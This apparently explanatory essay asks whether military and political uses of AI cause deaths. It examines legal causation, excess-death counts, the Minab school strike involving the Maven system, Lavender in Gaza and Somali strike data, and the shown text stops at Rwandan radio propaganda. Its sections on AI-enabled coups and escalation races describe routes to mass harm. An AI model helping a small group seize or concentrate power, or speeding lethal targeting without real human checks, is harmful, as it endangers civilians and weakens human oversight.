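# AI in politics and state rivalry: can it cause deaths, and how does that harm compare with the disruption of creative work?

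## The claim, and what counts as a death caused by AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does jobs which used to require a person's judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a chess move. Armies, governments and political campaigns use it. Film studios, publishers and advertising agencies use it too, which makes many illustrators, translators and actors fear for their living. People disagree about whether the military and political uses or the creative ones are more worrying.

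In an opinion column for the Scottish newspaper *The Press and Journal*, Catherine Deveney described creative workers' unease at AI pictures that had "won" art competitions. She thought the true risks were fraud, invasions of privacy and, above all, the manipulation of whole populations by people who want power. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay opposing industry leaders who had warned of human extinction, similarly argues from history that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to gather power and wealth.

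The strongest version of the claim is that AI that serves politics and national power can kill people, possibly by the million, because war, massacre and tyranny already kill on that scale and AI could make each of them easier. AI that makes pictures, text and music, on this view, mainly deprives people of income and work. A careful defender of the claim accepts that people who lose their living sometimes lose their health too, but argues that even the collapse of the market for illustrations could not cause destruction on the scale of a war.

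Not everyone accepts this ordering. An essay in Scientific American contrasted the theoretical apocalypse that AI companies like to warn about with harms already under way, such as wage theft through the software that now manages many workers. The essay was criticizing warnings of extinction, and propaganda and war are much less theoretical than that. But part of the criticism still applies, because a pay cut this month is certain, while a war that AI might help to start has an unknown probability. A claim about what AI *can* do doesn't establish how likely it is.

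### The systems involved

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can write an essay, answer a question or produce computer code by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on a language model.

Generative AI systems make new text, images, music, video or speech on request. One possible product is a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen.

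A ranking algorithm selects which posts a social media user sees, usually by predicting what will hold that user's attention. It doesn't write the posts, but it matters politically because a lie can do harm only if people see it, and the algorithm affects how many do.

A targeting system combines intelligence, such as drone video and phone locations, and proposes or prioritises targets for human commanders to approve. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes such software from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. According to the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), such decision support systems are fully integrated into current conflicts, where armed forces use them to plan attacks, choose targets and assess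 the results.

These categories overlap, which matters for the comparison. The *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. The same model can therefore draft a children's story and a thousand fake letters from voters. The claim compares uses of AI, but a ban or safeguard aimed at a particular model would often affect both uses.

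### Three routes to mass death

The first route is political manipulation that leads to public violence. Political manipulation means using AI to change what people believe or do politically, by deception, impersonation or persuasion at scale. For example, someone might fake a recording in which the leader of a minority calls for murder. Ranking algorithms spread it because outrage holds attention, some listeners believe it, a few of them pick up weapons, and the police fail to stop them. AI makes the recording easier to make and helps it reach more people, but some people must still be willing to kill, and the recording causes no deaths if any step fails.

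War between rival states is a more familiar way for large numbers of people to die, and AI could contribute to it. Armies use AI during wars to find targets and make decisions faster. Competition over AI may also push governments towards war, for instance if one expects a rival to become unbeatable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race in which developers or state-like actors rapidly build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Under that definition, a race can cause harm even if no government chooses war.

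The remaining route is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to do work that used to need many willing people, seizes power illegitimately, and then rules by force. Soldiers, police officers, clerks and informers can refuse an order. If software and machines do their jobs, that check weakens, and rulers can kill opponents with less fear that their own side will desert them. Much of the writing on concentrated power describes something milder. The definition of "power centralization" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI, with greater inequality as the result, but does not mention death. An expert could therefore think power centralization almost certain without expecting it to kill anyone.

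None of these routes requires AI to disobey anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, poses several independent catastrophic risks. One risk it lists is the misuse of an AGI that does exactly what its users intend, and making AI obedient would not remove that risk.

One route can also lead to another. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) discusses distorted public debate, concentrated power and an arms race together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives an example in which a race raises tension between states, an authoritarian regime emerges, and that regime uses AI to mount a cyberattack on an autonomous weapon. Assigning the deaths from such a sequence to a single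 route would be fairly arbitrary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes both concentrated power and mass unemployment as "systemic" risks, which arise from the way AI settles into society without any single system behaving badly. Deaths from AI in politics and the disruption of creative work may therefore share a mechanism, but they differ in what happens to the victims.

### Sole cause, necessary cause, contributing cause

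In an invented case, a targeting system used in a war matches phone records with drone video and lists a warehouse as a rocket store. The commander, who has a long list of targets to approve, looks at one image of the warehouse, sees nothing wrong and approves the strike. But the army that owned the warehouse left two years ago, and families who fled the fighting now live there. The strike kills eleven of them.

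AI was not the only cause of these deaths. The commander approved the strike, a pilot flew it, somebody failed to update a database, and two governments were at war. But hardly any death has a single cause. A rifle needs someone to fire it, and even an autonomous weapon needs someone to switch it on, so requiring AI to be the sole cause would decide the question before anyone looked at the evidence.

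Courts in the English-speaking world mostly start from a different question, which is whether the victim would have suffered this harm but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this the but-for test. For the warehouse, the test is whether the eleven would have died without the software, other things equal. The answer is a counterfactual judgement that depends on what would have taken the software's place. If human analysts would have worked from the same stale database and listed the same building, the families would have died anyway and the software made no difference. If analysts working by hand would have got through twenty buildings that week and never reached the warehouse, the software was necessary to the deaths. The aircraft might also have bombed another building and killed eleven other people, in which case the software changed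 who died but not how many.

The but-for test has a second weakness: what would have happened otherwise can be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a legal case in which a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls into the sea and drowns. Nobody can say with much confidence whether anybody would have thought to use the life preserver, thrown it in time, and thrown it far enough. The commander's case is no easier. The test also fails when each of two causes would have been enough. If two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, meet and burn it down together, the house would still have burned with only one of them, so the test absurdly implies that neither fire caused the loss. The same thing happens if a human analyst and the software independently propose the warehouse on the same morning and either proposal would have been enough.

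Contribution is the loosest of the standards. A contributing cause is a factor that made a death more likely or possible alongside other causes. Lawyers have tried to make this precise with tests such as NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), which counts something as a cause if it is a needed part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The software's proposal, the commander's approval and a working bomb make up such a set, and the other two would not be enough without the proposal, so the software counts as a cause. Each of the two fires also counts, but so do the phone network and the aircraft's fuel. American legal scholars proposed a "substantial factor" test that would let a court leave out the fuel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as circular and vague, and the test relies on intuition where a dispute over AI would need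 a rule.

Blanchard and Bruun write that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while a false output from a targeting system does harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it. They also warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own critical judgement. In common law, a later human act breaks the chain of causation only under demanding conditions. Among other things, the person must have acted with great culpability, usually on purpose, and independently of any motive the earlier party supplied. A commander who believed the software's output and was merely careless does not meet these conditions. One who knew about the families and bombed them anyway probably does, and the software is then only a tool she used.

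Lawmakers writing rules for AI have tended to use a contribution standard. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers the risk that a highly capable model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful American air strike. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or certain other harms. The European Commission (2025) added in draft guidance that the incident must be causal, or likely to be causal, for the harm. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission would count a wrong medical analysis by AI even if the patient was harmed only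 through a doctor's later decision. By the same reasoning, the warehouse case would count despite the commander's decision, but the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Excess deaths

Asking whether a factor contributed to deaths works reasonably well for one building but badly for totals, because the same death can be counted more than once. If ten factors each contributed to the same hundred deaths, crediting each factor with all of them produces a total of a thousand. To compare the death tolls of different harms, researchers need to count the deaths that would not have happened without each harm.

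Excess deaths are observed deaths minus the deaths one would have expected without the factor in question. Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2022), in *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality*, write the idea as an equation for each district and month of a crisis:

excess deaths = (actual death rate × actual population) − (expected death rate × expected population)

The two populations can differ, because without the crisis fewer people would have fled. The measure also includes deaths that no bomb caused directly. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) counts people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed or because they avoided care, and subtracts deaths that the pandemic averted, for example on empty roads during lockdowns, so the result can be negative. AI in war could in principle produce a negative figure too. The ICRC holds that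 legal duties fall on the humans using a system and never on the system itself, but it accepts that well-designed decision support may help reduce civilian harm.

Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred without the war. The first number is hard to measure in a war zone, and the second can only be estimated. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the toll depended heavily on that second number. The International Rescue Committee's *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* put excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007 at 5.4 million, assuming that without the war 1.5 people in every 1,000 would have died each month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Critics at the Human Security Report, a research project, thought Congo was much poorer than that average and preferred 2.0. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), when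 the critics recalculated the last three of the five surveys with a higher baseline, the toll fell from more than 2.8 million to less than 900,000. The Congo Research Group (2010) defended 1.5 as already cautious, because the 1984 census had given 1.3 and a UNICEF estimate for 1996 only 1.2.

The same number of deaths can give very different estimates of excess deaths, depending on the baseline. In a region of one million people where 2.2 per 1,000 die each month, a baseline of 1.5 implies 8,400 excess deaths a year, while a baseline of 2.0 implies 2,400.

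Estimating excess deaths is harder for AI, because it requires estimating how many people would have died in the same war or riot without the software. Checchi and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in Somalia when they tried to separate deaths due to exceptional food shortages from deaths due to decades of armed conflict. They needed district-level data on factors such as food prices and attacks, and assumptions about what those values would have been in a normal year. An equivalent estimate for targeting software would need a record of where and how heavily armies used it, which they seldom publish. If people who lose their work to generative AI die earlier as a result, those are excess deaths too, and a defender of the claim cannot exclude them as indirect while counting wartime deaths from disease.

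### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigations of particular strikes, such as the one on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, can show whether software contributed to known deaths, though they rarely reveal what the same army would have done without it. Casualty records count the dead but usually contain little about how targets were chosen. Field studies of propaganda can compare places with more and less exposure to it, which gives a rough counterfactual, but the legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that AI-generated manipulation can be hard to detect. Persuasion experiments assign messages to people at random, so they can measure how a message changes answers on a questionnaire, but they don't measure its effect on killings. Simulated nuclear crises show which moves language models pick when nothing is at stake. Theories of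 war and of coups can establish how AI might lead to mass death and under what conditions, but not how often this would happen or how many people would die; *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists military escalation among the dangers whose possible losses follow an unknown distribution. Studies of creative workers can measure lost income and jobs, but would register deaths only if they followed people's health for long enough. Expert surveys can put all of these harms on one scale, with "catastrophic" meaning, for example, more than a million deaths, but they collect judgement, much of it based on the other kinds of evidence described here.

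## Investigations and casualty records of strikes planned with AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The case resembles the invented warehouse in that an old record described a military site, civilians had used the site for years, and targeting software passed the record to people who were short of time. Reporters have probably reconstructed this strike in more detail than any other involving AI, although much of the detail comes from anonymous officials.

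### The school in Minab

For *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bloomberg reporters spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and to more than two dozen other people who explained targeting procedures or gave background. The officials described a series of smaller mistakes and several missed chances to catch them, rather than one catastrophic decision.

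The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American military had classified the site years earlier as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful armed force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and playground markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff rely on that database, and nobody corrected its entry for the site.

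According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that the people choosing targets had used seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. That doesn't quite fit, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls from 2017 and the playground from 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too coarse, or someone missed the school in them. Each explanation would shift the blame slightly.

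In the last days of February, just after negotiations with Iran collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. According to The New Indian Express's reconstruction of the strike, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had put the IRGC's naval division high on its target list because the division guards the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz.

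Centcom's staff entered the Minab site, under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates. Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders and helps them choose and rank targets. Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and working out how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

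A proposed target then has to pass through the rest of what the military calls the kill chain, the steps that lead from a piece of intelligence to a launched weapon. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all taken part. They remained highly confident throughout that the Minab site was military. Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

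Centcom's civilian harm team might also have asked what the building was, but nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. The Biden administration had built up teams to prevent civilian harm after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting their staff by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one. Civilian harm reviews were routine in recent years but never compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about this site.

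Sources disagree on how many people died. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Minab's general prosecutor gave the most detailed count in early April, listing 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). United Nations investigators also put the toll at 156 or more (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). The Iranian state broadcaster gave 168 (Press TV, *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*, 2026). A Bulgarian report, *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* (Fakti.bg), gives 175 killed and 95 injured, and counts 168 schoolgirls among the dead. If the prosecutor's list is right,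 the number of schoolgirls is wrong, because 73 of the 120 pupils on the list were boys. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 deaths for the number of girls. The prosecutor's figure of 156 seems the safest, since its parts add up and the UN investigators used the same number.

### What the public knows about the inquiry

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials said that it had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that the report would not appear before the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been stated. The finding that people relied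 too heavily on AI is therefore known only through officials' accounts, and outsiders cannot check its wording or evidence.

These officials may have found it more comfortable to blame software and a defense secretary's budget cuts than the colleagues who approved the target. But parts of their account don't depend on their honesty, since anyone can buy the satellite images that show the walls and the football pitch. They also admitted failures by the military's own analysts and database managers.

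In a September report, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran separately found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike on the school was a war crime. It held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on the same day that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. It also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings, and President Trump had said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The mission's conclusion about verification doesn't depend on whether planners used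 AI, since an attacker has to verify the target whatever tools it uses.

Palantir denies that its software was to blame for the strike. A spokesperson said that there was no evidence against the software, and that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not promise.

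### Did AI cause the deaths in Minab?

AI was not the sole cause, and none of these accounts describes it that way. It is harder to judge whether the school would have been bombed without Maven. The building had been misclassified years before the war. Any planner would have wanted to hit the IRGC's navy early, and staff drawing up the list by hand would have looked in the same database, so they could easily have proposed the same building.

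Without Maven, staff would have worked more slowly and might have left the school for later. If the strike had come even a day later, on Sunday, the building might have been nearly empty, because few parents send their children to school once bombing has started. Staff who knew that no software was helping them might also have asked for a new image. But the time Maven saved on a list was a matter of hours, and the officials blamed the shortage of time mainly on the order for a huge and sudden attack. A military with such an order and no Maven might have rushed just as badly.

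It is much easier to show that Maven contributed to the deaths than to show that they would not have happened without it. By the officials' account, a stale database entry, a Maven recommendation, human approval and two working missiles were together enough to destroy the school, and would not have been enough without the recommendation. Palantir's denial is compatible with this, because software can work as designed and still contribute to deaths if its users believe it checks things it doesn't. The number of deaths at Minab that would not have happened without AI could therefore be anything from none to all 156. Publishing the report might not narrow that range much, since an inquiry into what went wrong need not examine what Centcom would have done without Maven.

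### Automation bias and the speed of review

Automation bias, or excessive trust in machines, can lead people to act on a wrong output, as when an officer approves a mistaken target because the software ranked it highly. It can also lead them to do nothing because the software gave no warning. The officials described something similar at Minab. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence would have been reassured when no flag appeared.

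Lack of time makes the bias worse. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, illustrates this with an invented strike. Software intercepts a text message, translates it and links it to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system has rated his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the threshold for treating someone as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. She can see some machine-translated social media posts, his phone contacts and records of his movements. She looks at only part of this before confirming the score, and her commanders quickly sign off.

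The story is fiction by a critic of military AI, so it can't show how often such things happen, but it does show what a real check would require. Every piece of evidence against Christo came from another program. To test the translation, the analyst needs someone who speaks the dialect, and to test the phone records, she needs to find out who the contacts are and why he called them. She can't do either in three minutes. Rereading the evidence more quickly would not help, because the mistake is in how the programs produced it.

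Having several reviewers gives less protection when they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people check each target using separate evidence, and each misses a wrong target 30% of the time. All five would miss the same wrong target only about once in 400 cases. If all five instead rely on one database entry, an error that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others, and together they will miss a wrong target nearly 30% of the time. The Minab target passed several reviewers who had all inherited the same false classification. Tight deadlines encourage reliance on a shared source, because the quickest way to check a fact is to look it up in the database that everybody else uses.

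Speed also affects how reviewers treat their doubts. Approving a target takes only a signature, while rejecting it takes an explanation and perhaps a phone call to another office. A reviewer with a week can follow up a vague suspicion about a wall in a photograph, but she probably can't when hundreds of targets are waiting.

### Lavender in Gaza

Maven's part in the Minab strike concerned a building, whereas the Israeli military has reportedly used software to pick out people, on a far larger scale. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, described a system called Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At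 its peak it had flagged about 37,000 people.

The officers said the army approved general use of the list after staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90% correct. They said everybody knew that the other 10% were wrongly listed, and that these included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

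At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At half an hour per name, the same list would take one person about nine years, though an army could assign fifty people and finish in a little over two months. The officers' account implies that commanders did not think the extra accuracy was worth the extra staff time.

The 10% figure came from a sample whose method nobody outside the army has examined. If it is right, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 is not a count of deaths, and it excludes bystanders. The officers said that commanders had permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant, often at his home. Under such a rule, bystanders killed beside correctly identified men could greatly outnumber the people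 Lavender misidentified.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since software that cross-references intelligence could also produce a ranked list of suspects. The main dispute is over what the analysts did. Six officers say the independent examination was often a formality, while the military says it was required. Both could be true, because people may spend only 20 seconds on a required review. The public has no records that could settle the dispute.

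For an individual wrongly flagged, the but-for test may be easier to apply than it was at Minab. If no human analyst had ever suspected a man, and an officer authorised a strike on him because Lavender listed him, he would very probably be alive without the software. The test is much harder to apply to the war as a whole. The same officers said that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the army had used attacks of this kind only against senior commanders, and that it then decided to extend them to ordinary fighters. People made that decision, which created a demand for tens of thousands of names that human analysts could hardly have met. Without Lavender the army might have dropped fewer bombs, or it might have dropped as many on targets chosen in other ways. Gaza's health ministry has counted tens of thousands of dead, but its count doesn't record how the Israeli military selected each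 target, so nobody can say what share of them died because of Lavender.

### The reply that humans make the final decision

Militaries usually respond to these concerns by saying that humans make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said during the Iran campaign that AI helped staff to process huge quantities of information while humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when. Several governments have given the same assurance about nuclear weapons. The New Indian Express wrote that no published account shows an AI system choosing by itself to bomb the school in Minab.

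As far as the evidence goes, that is correct, and it matters for responsibility, because nobody should be able to escape a war crimes charge by blaming a computer. But a commander can be fully responsible for a strike that she would never have thought of without the software, so her responsibility does not rule out the software as a cause. According to the officials, the people who approved the Minab strike believed what they had been told, so under the legal rule on later human acts described earlier, their approval probably did not break the chain of causation.

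An army could strengthen this reply by publishing how many of the software's proposals its reviewers reject, and how many of those rejections turn out to be right. If reviewers rejected one proposal in five, human review would clearly be affecting the outcome. A rejection rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because either excellent software or inattentive reviewers could produce it. The army could tell which by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers caught, as airport security managers do when they test screeners with fake weapons in luggage. None of the armies discussed here has published such a test for its targeting staff.

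### Somalia before and after Maven

A comparison of many strikes from before and after the software was introduced might show what would have happened without AI. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) attempted this for American strikes in Somalia. The American news site The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme from which the system at Centcom takes its name. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place. The programme produced both the planning software that Centcom used for Iran and computer vision software that detects vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military brought Maven's AI to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December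 2017. The video software was the relevant part there, so the Somali figures are evidence about an early detection tool and not about the system behind the Minab list.

Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article in The Intercept, gives the counts of strikes and deaths for the two years on either side of December 2017, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

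| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike.

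The increase in harm per strike could mean that strikes became more dangerous for civilians, or it could be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, since one strike on a crowded farm can change it a lot.

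### Other explanations for the Somali figures

The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but Maven was not the only change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required American forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, also describes the changes of 2017 as a lower threshold for strikes and a weaker standard of certainty about civilian casualties. Even without any software, each of these changes would be expected to raise the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both.

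The timing supports the rules as an explanation. US Africa Command, which runs American operations on most of the continent, reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in early 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Most of the 2017 strikes probably came before Maven. If so, the campaign was already growing when the software arrived. Strikes also jumped again after Trump returned to office. Oladipo cites a count by the think tank New America of 144 strikes by one year into his second term, more than half the total for his whole first term. Maven had been available for years by then, so its arrival can't explain the second jump.

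Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that reached a similar view over a longer period. Its reporters used Airwars data to review 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025, and linked the number of civilians killed and wounded to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. They also found that strikes at night caused the most civilian casualties, a pattern with no obvious link to AI, and explained that a suspect is easier to find at home and his family is there with him.

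Maven may still have contributed. Its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up targeting, so the looser rules may have permitted strikes that the software made easier to find. To separate the two effects, a researcher would want data on strikes in a country that got the looser rules without Maven, or a list of which Somali strikes used it. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes involved AI. Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role across a large sample is "nigh impossible". The counts support his main finding that civilian deaths rose after Maven's introduction, but they don't establish that Maven caused the rise.

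### How reliable the counts are

The counts are also disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported Airwars' estimate that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while Africa Command had admitted to two. In 2019, Africa Command responded to such claims by saying that al-Shabaab, the Islamist group it was fighting, had used old or doctored footage and pressed local people into making false reports. That may well be true of some claims, but the command's own denials have also been unreliable. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* includes a strike at El Burr on 1 April 2018 that killed two to four civilians, including one child. Africa Command denied for a year that it had killed any civilians there, then admitted it.

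Airwars' figures have also changed. In 2020 its minimum for the whole period since 2007 was 71 civilian deaths, but the minimums for the four years in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104. Either Airwars has added incidents and raised its estimates since 2020, or the two counts include different kinds of report. The comparison could still be right, but it would be distorted if strikes were easier for researchers to learn about after 2017 than before, for example because journalists and human rights groups paid more attention once the campaign grew.

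### A strike in Barisha

One strike in Shabibi's article is much clearer evidence about causation than the totals are. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was travelling home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

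If Manson's book is right about the detection, the two men would very probably have survived if the software had not been used. The people watching had already missed the vehicle, so no analyst was about to propose it as a target. The software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that the vehicle was a threat. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

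Barisha shows that AI can determine whether particular people live or die. It also shows why better detection does not automatically protect civilians. If an observer misses a car full of farm workers, they are spared, but software that detects more people will find more people to attack unless it also gets better at identifying them.

### The case that AI makes targeting more precise

The people who build and buy these systems argue that the systems protect civilians. Asked about Somalia, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The argument is partly sensible, because people make terrible mistakes without AI. They did so in the Kabul strike, which an Air Force inspector blamed partly on confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits what one already believes. Software doesn't get tired, and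 it can compare a database entry with every later image of the same place, which no analyst has time to do for 1,000 targets.

The Minab strike offers some support for this. Afterward, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If an earlier version had connected the analyst's 2019 note with the main database, Maven might have prevented the strike on the school. But the only public evidence that the new check works is that one anonymous remark, and there's no figure for how many bad targets it misses.

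The evidence that Maven was precise in its early years is poor. Manson reports that its first generation of models was less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced harm in Somalia. That doesn't rule out a reduction, because looser rules might have led to even more deaths per strike without Maven.

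Precision can mean either hitting the point aimed at or choosing the right target. A Tomahawk is precise in the first sense, and at Minab it landed where its crew aimed it and killed the children. A more accurate missile doesn't protect civilians when somebody has chosen the wrong target.

Even software that improves the choice of targets could leave more civilians dead, because the total is the number of strikes times the deaths per strike. When American strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the toll at 25. An army that values Maven for its speed is likely to use some of the time it saves to attack more targets. Defenders of such software can answer that faster strikes may shorten a war, or that a well-armed country may never have to fight one. If so, AI has saved lives that no casualty record could include, and estimating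 how many would require a theory of how wars start.

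## Field evidence that propaganda and online content lead to killings

Unlike a targeting list, which goes to an officer with aircraft, a broadcast or a Facebook post reaches thousands of people, nearly all of whom will never kill anyone. Researchers have to work out whether it led a few people to kill who otherwise would not have. Asking the killers doesn't help much, because a defendant on trial for murder has good reason to blame the radio. Economists have had more success comparing places that a message reached with similar places that it missed. The best such comparison covers events in 1994, long before deepfakes existed.

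### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 somebody shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and many ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people in about three months, often in their own villages.

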